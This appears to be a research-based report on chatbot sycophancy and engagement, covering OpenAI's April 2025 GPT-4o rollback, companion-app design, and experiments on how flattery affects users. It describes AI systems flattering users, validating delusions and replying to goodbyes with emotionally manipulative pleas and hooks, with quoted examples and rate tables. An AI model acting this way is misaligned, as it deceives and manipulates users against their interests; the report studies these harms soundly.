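OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery. Fortune reported that it told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential and encouraged another who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. A hacker who claimed to have extracted the new instructions said they included a direction to avoid "sycophantic flattery", according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

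OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could help because people sometimes regret advice they liked at first. But much depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it counts returning users as satisfied, it will include people who return because they depend on the chatbot.

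### What the New York Times added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The reporters and OpenAI agree that users in the A/B test liked the update, that some staff had misgivings, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Both blame training that gave too much weight to users' approval. The Times adds detail about what the company measured and what its staff objected to.

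In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the Times that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, engineers produced many versions of GPT-4o, chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested them on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said only that the testers liked the model, though it listed patterns of use among the things that A/B tests measure.

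OpenAI and the Times differ more about the warnings. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The Times reports that members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too ready to praise users. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but did not raise it in the formal test results. The difference matters because it is easier for a company to excuse overlooking vague unease than overruling a clear description of the fault.

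The accounts also describe the replacement differently. OpenAI said that it had returned users to a version with more balanced behaviour. That version was GG, which dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly criticised as too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the most flattering version but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that was still somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI accepted this to keep a more capable model, which is a different motive from wanting people to talk for longer.

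The HH test comes close to the comparison of flattering and non-flattering versions that three former consumer protection officials later asked about. The team responsible for tone judged HH too flattering, and the company's data showed that more people came back to it. But HH may also have differed from the other versions in memory, coding or intuition, so flattery was not necessarily the reason people came back. A proper test would change only the amount of flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also don't report how large the increase was.

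The test also failed to predict the wider public's reaction. Many of the most vocal users hated HH within hours. This may be because people who post complaints differ from the average user, or because praise is pleasant in a few replies but irritating after a weekend. OpenAI monitored early use during those two days but did not report in its post-mortem whether use rose or fell, so the public reaction does not establish that flattery reduced engagement.

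OpenAI had some warning before April. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Concern about emotional attachment goes back further. Gretchen Krueger worked on policy research at OpenAI in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." These warnings were not about HH, but they make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected trouble.

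### Code Orange

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and was better at challenging delusions. Some users found it cold and missed GPT-4o.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He also said, in the Times's paraphrase, that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year.

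This is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the April test, because it came after the company had seen what a flattering model could do. It suggests that managers saw the cooler personality as a commercial problem. At about the same time, OpenAI let customers choose a "friendly" personality and announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults. Altman justified the change by saying the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

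However, a target for daily users does not specify a method, and faster replies, better answers and fewer mistakes would also bring people back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone ordered more flattery or weakened a safeguard to meet the goal. The word "safer" may be theirs rather than Turley's. If so, Turley may have been complaining about the model's tone without weighing it against safety.

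OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." This is a reasonable measure, and most software makers use it. But dependent users return too, so a company also needs to know how its frequent users are doing before it can call engagement healthy.

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over Google's progress and delayed the advertising plans so that staff could improve ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman wanted better personalisation, speed and reliability, and Turley spoke of making the assistant "more intuitive and personal", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. OpenAI was willing to postpone new income to keep its users. Competition can therefore influence a chatbot's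 design as well as advertising can, and a ban on ads would not remove the pressure from rivals.

### One release or a general policy

OpenAI's post-mortem alone establishes that, in one release, the company gave data on what users liked more weight than the doubts of expert staff. The Times's sources say this data included daily return rates. The case therefore combines the two routes from commercial interest to behaviour. OpenAI trained the model on approval, which made it more flattering, and then chose a version that had done well on both approval and use. The evidence about return rates comes from employees' accounts, and nobody has shown that OpenAI would have rejected HH if users had liked it but not come back more often.

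Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that return rates influenced the choice between versions, but they attribute HH's flattery to training on exchanges that users liked, and they write that the company destabilised some users "inadvertently". Some summaries of their investigation claim more than this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes it as showing that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to increase interaction.

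Several of OpenAI's actions would be hard to reconcile with a policy of making people dependent. Its rules discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew HH within four days. It replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model and announced that it would retire the old one in February 2026 despite protests from users attached to it, as Fortune (2026) reported. It has also added reminders to take breaks, which its spokesperson cited when eight states sued, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saw the April update as a failure of control, telling Goldman that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

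Other evidence suggests that the problem went beyond one mistake. GG was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it. The Times says that a series of updates in early 2025 increased use of ChatGPT while making it behave more like a friend. The Decoder also cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. This evidence is consistent with a company that pursued growth and was slow to check what was producing it. OpenAI may have been careless, even seriously so, without intending to make users dependent.

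The April update also can't account for most of the alleged harm, because people used HH for only a few days. Someone whose crisis developed over months was mostly talking to other versions. Lawsuits still use OpenAI's statements about the update as evidence against GPT-4o generally. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The complaint also alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and cut months of testing to a week to rush GPT-4o to market. This allegation is about the original launch in May 2024, so even if true, it does not explain how OpenAI chose HH a year later.

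Internal documents could settle more of this. Some have become public in other litigation, but those described in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) concern the threat to news publishers. In June 2026, four days after OpenAI confidentially filed to go public, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed its records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026). The most useful records would be the full A/B results for HH and its rival versions, and the messages in which managers explained their choice. Similar records for GG and GPT-5 would show whether return rates regularly decided which version people got.

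## Features that lengthen conversations and build attachment

OpenAI has the records that would explain why it chose one model over another, but anyone with a phone can see much of the rest of a chatbot's design. Developers decide whether it has a name and a voice, what it remembers, when it sends notifications and what happens when someone tries to leave. They can change all of these without retraining the model, some in the app's code and others in the system prompt, which users normally don't see. Developers train models to put the system prompt ahead of the user's requests, according to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), so a company can change how a chatbot ends its replies by adding a sentence to the prompt.

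### Names, voices and expressed feelings

A persona gives a chatbot a name and a personality, and often a face and a life story. People who want role-play need a character to talk to, and Knox and colleagues point out that voice assistants can help people with limited mobility. A persona could also increase use, because it is harder to end a conversation with a character that seems to care than to close an ordinary app.

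*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) audited five popular companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. A researcher followed a script on each app, from creating an account to buying and cancelling a subscription. The team recorded 171 instances of human-like design. The most common kind implied that the character had feelings, desires or other inner states. Replika, for example, has a "diary" of what the character did while the user was away. It also shows the character behind its subscription offers.

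The audit did not measure whether these features kept people talking. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) provides some evidence from interviews with 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. One man had wanted to leave the app Kindroid but went back because his companions could wave and move their mouths as they talked. Chen and Hiniker recruited on social media and contacted people who had already posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such attachment is.

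### Memory

A chatbot with memory stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, so users don't have to explain their job or their allergies again. Memory also makes it harder to switch to another chatbot, which would know nothing about them. Being remembered can feel like affection. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she felt that her companion genuinely cared because he often recalled small details.

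Some companies use memory to sell upgrades. Paradot told Rauh's team that it was creating memories, then showed them an offer to upgrade when they tried to read those memories. None of this shows how much memory increases use. To find out, a company would have to compare otherwise identical chatbots with and without memory.

### Closing questions

Many chatbots end a reply with a question or an offer to do more. Ending this way is useful when a request is unclear or a task has an obvious next step. It also gives the user something to type and makes not replying feel like leaving a question unanswered.

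Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly complained that chatbots prolonged conversations. The six-month study included 18 adults in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. All 18 gave an initial interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave exit interviews. One participant said that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". When another told it to stop asking questions, it sent one more message to say it wouldn't bother her. A third said that the constant questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a conversation with a human therapist then resolved the problem.

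The same people also valued getting support that was immediate, cheap and free of judgement. Several had lost access to therapy or could not afford it. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved to personal ones.

The sample is small and self-selected, and Vecchione and colleagues warn that it may over-represent people who think carefully about their chatbot use. Keeping a diary may also have changed what participants noticed. The researchers excluded people in acute distress, so the study provides little evidence about the crises described in the lawsuits. Its title also claims more than its method can establish, since users can't see why a company built a feature.

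### Notifications and rewards

Chatbots can send notifications that users asked for, such as appointment reminders, but companion apps also send messages in the character's voice to people who have stopped talking. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend when her AI companion messaged her to ask why she was with a person instead of him.

Linky sent Rauh's team dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for switching notifications on. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave a daily reward for opening the app and had levels that rose as the user's "relationship" with a character progressed. Rauh and colleagues did not measure how often these features brought people back.

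### Weak stopping points

Unlike a person, a chatbot never gets tired or has to be somewhere, so it can continue a conversation indefinitely. This is part of its value to someone who is awake and anxious at three in the morning. Diary entries in the study by Vecchione and colleagues describe sessions of 15 minutes to four hours. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found that unlimited topics and the ability to run several chats drew people into long sessions.

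Chatbot conversations have no natural endpoint because of how the technology works, so the lack of one is weak evidence that companies intend to prolong them. But some apps add obstacles to leaving. HiWaifu, for example, showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters every time the user closed a chat.

Designing a good ending is also difficult. Knox and colleagues give the example of Tamagotchis, electronic pets from the 1990s that died if children neglected them, which distressed some of those children. In a gentler version, the pet grew up, found a partner and moved away.

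### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best measurements concern the moment when a user leaves. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which an app can use as a sign that they are about to leave. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and in some of the longest the share was above half.

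The team then tested how six companion apps reply to farewells, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
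| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app the team included as a contrast. With Flourish, the average is 31.2%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Some implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer questions (20%), hinted at something interesting to keep the user there (16%) or described physically holding the user back (13%). About 3% ignored the goodbye. The shares total more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic.

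To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave then or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

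| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

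All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, though the average message counts give a ratio nearer 16. Both figures make the effect seem larger than it was, because most people sent nothing after the neutral reply. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average.

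The curiosity hook worked by making people want to know what came next. Anger partly explained the effect of the other replies. It led people to send more messages and write more words but not to stay longer, which suggests that they were telling the chatbot off. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, and guilt had no measurable effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely.

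In a third experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

Needy, demanding and coercive replies made people want to leave the app for good, so a company that cares about long-term use has a reason to remove them. The curiosity hook kept people longest and did not significantly raise their intention to quit, so customers are unlikely to punish a company for using it, at least while they don't recognise it. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), summarising De Freitas's August 2026 talk, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation once they perceive an intent to manipulate.

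The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have wanted to leave yet, and a curiosity hook invites at least one reply from anyone who wants to hear the rest. The experiments also did not test whether people came back the next day. About half of Replika users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), and guilt may affect them far more than it affected participants who had known the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes.

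### Tests of general-purpose models

Companion apps sell relationships, so general assistants may not behave the same way. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four general-purpose models: Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The test used 368 messages, based on themes in 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship, in which a user confides in the chatbot, gives it a name or declares love. Another model, Qwen3, judged whether each answer encouraged companionship (for example, by claiming feelings or inviting more conversation) or set boundaries (for example, by directing the user to other people).

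All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries, Gemma most and Phi-4 least. The rarest kind of reply presented the chatbot as better than human company. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but it set few boundaries, and fewer than o3-mini, when users disclosed loneliness or distress.

The benchmark counts follow-up questions as a retention strategy, although some are only polite, and it uses one model to judge a single reply from another. It also tested models without the apps built around them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found differences between the chat version of a model and the version developers use through an API, which lets software connect to the model. Kaffee's results are therefore uncertain evidence of what people saw in the apps in 2025, and weaker evidence about today's models.

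Gemma's result also complicates the claim about motive. Google lets anyone download and run Gemma for free, and earns nothing directly from longer conversations with downloaded copies. Like the sycophancy of the non-profit Allen Institute's models, Gemma's warm replies may be a by-product of ordinary training, although Google may have trained Gemma much as it trains its commercial models.

### What the features show about intent

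A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone choosing it, because training rewards agreement. But to send users dozens of notifications a day, someone has to write the code, decide how often it runs and choose whether it is on by default. Features like this are therefore better evidence of deliberate choice than flattery is. Vecchione and colleagues similarly distinguish human-like cues, which they consider design choices, from sycophancy, which may emerge in training.

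Outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer chose a feature. Of the 171 human-like elements in the five companion apps, Rauh and colleagues traced 67 to the interface and 84 to text or images the model had generated, and could not separate the two in the other 20. Questions at the end of replies and clingy responses to a goodbye are usually generated text. A developer may have asked for them in the system prompt, or the model may have learned them in training. On some apps, users write the characters. One companion in Chen and Hiniker's study threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave, but another user had based it on a mentally ill character from a book.

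De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the manipulative farewells into their apps or the models learned them. The differences between apps don't answer that question. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them, but it also differs from the others in purpose and ownership. Chai's researchers openly trained models for longer conversations, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the other five apps. The team tested both Flourish and Chai through APIs, which may have affected the results for those two apps.

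A deliberate feature can still have an innocent purpose, so one test is whether the company would have built it even if longer use were worth nothing. Memory and voice easily pass this test. It is much harder to explain why a company indifferent to use would pay people to turn on notifications or would interrupt them as they close a chat. The evidence that designers wanted more use is therefore strong for some companion apps, but it does not show what the makers of ChatGPT intended.

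### Why a feature is not proof of harm

Rauh and colleagues also counted 276 dark patterns in the five apps. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended this. Many of the examples involved selling subscriptions. The count reflects the researchers' judgement of the screens, because the audit did not track how users fared.

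The same feature can help one person and hurt another. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion that falsely claimed to share his autism and family troubles, but he said that talking to it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. An invented history could deepen someone else's isolation. A company could find out whether a feature helps or hurts more often by turning it off for a random group of users and asking everyone, months later, about their sleep, their friendships and whether they wished they had used the app less.

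## What flattery does to users in experiments and models

Researchers can run smaller versions of that test by randomly assigning volunteers to a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Random assignment should spread people who seek out flattery and people who avoid it evenly across the two groups.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known experiments appear in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues published in the journal *Science* in March 2026. They began by measuring how often 11 models took the user's side. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and seven models that anyone can download. The team used three sets of prompts:

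- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, all of them posts on which readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action. On average, the models sided with the writer on 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models "48% more". This apparently means 48 percentage points more, or about 87%, because the article labels each model with its difference from the human figure. The article's main figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do.

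These rates can be misleading. Humans score zero on the Reddit posts only because the team chose posts where readers had condemned the writer. For advice and harmful acts, the rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. These made up more than two-thirds of a typical model's replies, so a user asking for advice was more likely to get a neutral reply than an explicit endorsement. Developers have also since replaced many of these models.

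Three experiments with 2,405 American adults then tested how flattering replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that the team had made either flattering or not. The table shows the effect of flattery in points on a seven-point scale.

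| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

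The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. In the live chat, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and cut their willingness to apologise, take the first step or change their behaviour by about 10%. The experiments came closest to measuring behaviour when participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received unflattering replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

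A warm tone changed neither judgement. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, so a colder style or an "AI" label would probably not help. The experiment on labels is the main addition since the October 2025 preprint, which reported two experiments with 1,604 people and a headline figure of 50%.

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and they report that people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap between the groups could mean that flattery made people more certain, that criticism made them less certain, or both. In the live chat, some participants may also have been right about their conflicts.

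Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks, people with a flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people with a neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. The two teams measured different things, but the results suggest that part of the harm comes from the absence of criticism. If so, removing praise from a chatbot's replies may achieve little unless it also disagrees with people when they are wrong.

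### Why users' ratings matter

In Cheng's experiments, flattering replies made participants less willing to apologise, but participants rated those replies higher, trusted the model more and, in the live chat, said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. A company that relied on thumbs-up ratings or return rates would therefore probably have favoured the flattering model.

A company cannot count on users to notice the problem, since participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". To detect the harm, a developer would have to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether users considered the other person's side.

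Cheng and colleagues conclude that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." Their evidence about engagement is weaker, because they asked people whether they would return and did not observe whether they did. Ibrahim and colleagues came a little closer to observing behaviour by having 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one, and they tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. But they had exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, and a preference formed that quickly may not last.

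### How a rational user could come to believe something false

Lawsuits describe false beliefs that grew over weeks of conversation, and no ethical experiment could try to produce them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model instead. Their simulated user is a Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a probability that a claim is true and revises it according to how well each new piece of evidence fits. The user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

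1. The user states an opinion, choosing each one as often as she believes it. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 30% of rounds.
2. The bot privately looks at two relevant facts, such as the result of a study and one child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one fact. In some share of rounds, it flatters the user by reporting whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. In the rest, it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully.
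4. The user revises her belief as if the bot had picked the fact at random, and the next round begins.

Each reply changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at 50% reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once the replies supporting it outnumber the others by 12, which brings the odds to 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. It happens in less than 1% of conversations with a bot that never flatters, but in about half with one that always flatters, because that bot reinforces the first opinion the user voices, which is equally likely to be true or false.

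The team simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of flattery. Even when the bot flattered in 10% of rounds, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot, because a validating reply strengthens the user's belief, so she voices it more often and receives more validation. A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer.

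Chandra and colleagues then simulated two remedies. One restricted the bot to true statements, which made spirals rarer but did not prevent them, because the bot could still choose which true facts to present. At least one of its two facts points towards the falsehood 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so when the user voices the false opinion, a bot that always flatters can support it with a true fact that often. An impartial bot would do so in 40% of rounds.

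The other remedy was to warn the user how a flattering bot chooses its replies. She then estimates from the conversation how often this one flatters. If it flatters almost every time, she notices, stops trusting it and remains unsure about vaccines. If it flatters less often, she learns that it is sometimes informative and keeps giving its replies some weight, so an unlucky run of replies can mislead her. When the bot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot. Combining the remedies did not solve the problem either. Selected truths misled warned users more than invented facts did, probably because the truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

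The remaining risk to a warned user is small, however. If her assumptions about the bot are correct, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that small risks matter when chatbots have so many users, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

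Several assumptions drive these results:

- **The user has no other source of information.** She goes through 100 rounds without asking a friend or a doctor. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) notes that earlier models of delusional spiralling all leave out outside influences, and considers whether a few well-connected, aware people could stop false beliefs from spreading.
- **The unwarned user trusts the bot completely.** Her reasoning is flawless, but she is wrong about how the bot chooses its replies.
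- **Both claims start out equally plausible.** Someone who gives a strange idea a 1% chance will mostly voice the opposite view, and a flattering bot will then strengthen her true belief. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that more initial confidence in the truth makes spirals rarer.
- **The bot flatters every opinion equally often.** A real chatbot may agree about a business plan and object to a plan to stop taking medication.

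The model shows that flattery could mislead a careful reasoner, but it doesn't measure how often flattery misleads real people. They may be harder to mislead than the simulated user because they have friends to talk to, or easier because they want the belief to be true.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot showed them another sequence. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about as few as with a chatbot told to show examples that fitted the person's guess (8.4%). GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic versions did.

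The discovery rate was 11.8% with a chatbot that was told to praise people's thinking but not told which examples to show. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than praise, which fits the finding that a truthful chatbot can still mislead. But the task took about five minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the answer.

Real conversations provide some indirect evidence of a feedback loop. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found that chat logs from 19 people who had developed delusions fitted a model of mutual influence better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. They caution that such patterns do not prove causation.

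### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied longer use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

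People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. This is experimental evidence that a design feature can lengthen conversations, which the audits of companion apps could not provide.

Longer use did not come with worse outcomes in those groups. Among people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time, both voice groups ended slightly less lonely (by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale) and slightly less dependent (by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale) than the text group. Personal topics left people 0.03 points lonelier but 0.06 points less dependent than a free choice of topic.

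Even these comparisons are not fully randomized, because the assigned condition affected how long people talked. Comparing people with equal use therefore means comparing different kinds of people. Someone who spends six minutes a day talking to the chatbot is a typical user of the engaging voice but a keener than average user of text.

The trial's most worrying result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with others and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for their starting scores. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonely and then talked to ChatGPT more.

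Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole trial, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.65, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to chatbots for hours a day. It also did not compare flattering and non-flattering versions of ChatGPT.

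### Later trials of attachment and loneliness

A larger trial did vary how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. The team adjusted the internal activity of an open Meta model to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that expressed emotions and talked about its supposed experiences.

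Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100, and their wish for future AI companionship by almost as much. People initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed this pattern.

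People became most attached to the moderately warm versions, and the warmest put some people off. Over the month, warmth had no measurable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being. The trial shows that design can cause attachment, but it doesn't show that attachment makes people worse off within a month. Developers can also learn from it that ratings collected after one conversation overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a few weeks later.

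In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. But they spent as much time with others, felt just as well understood by them and showed no loss of intellectual humility. The difference in satisfaction was small, and the team had classed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The set topics also involved questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep, where flattery is most likely to do harm.

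Repeated use seems to affect how people feel about a chatbot more than memory does, at least at first. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions remembered earlier conversations or used information about the person from a survey. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people thought a chatbot was.

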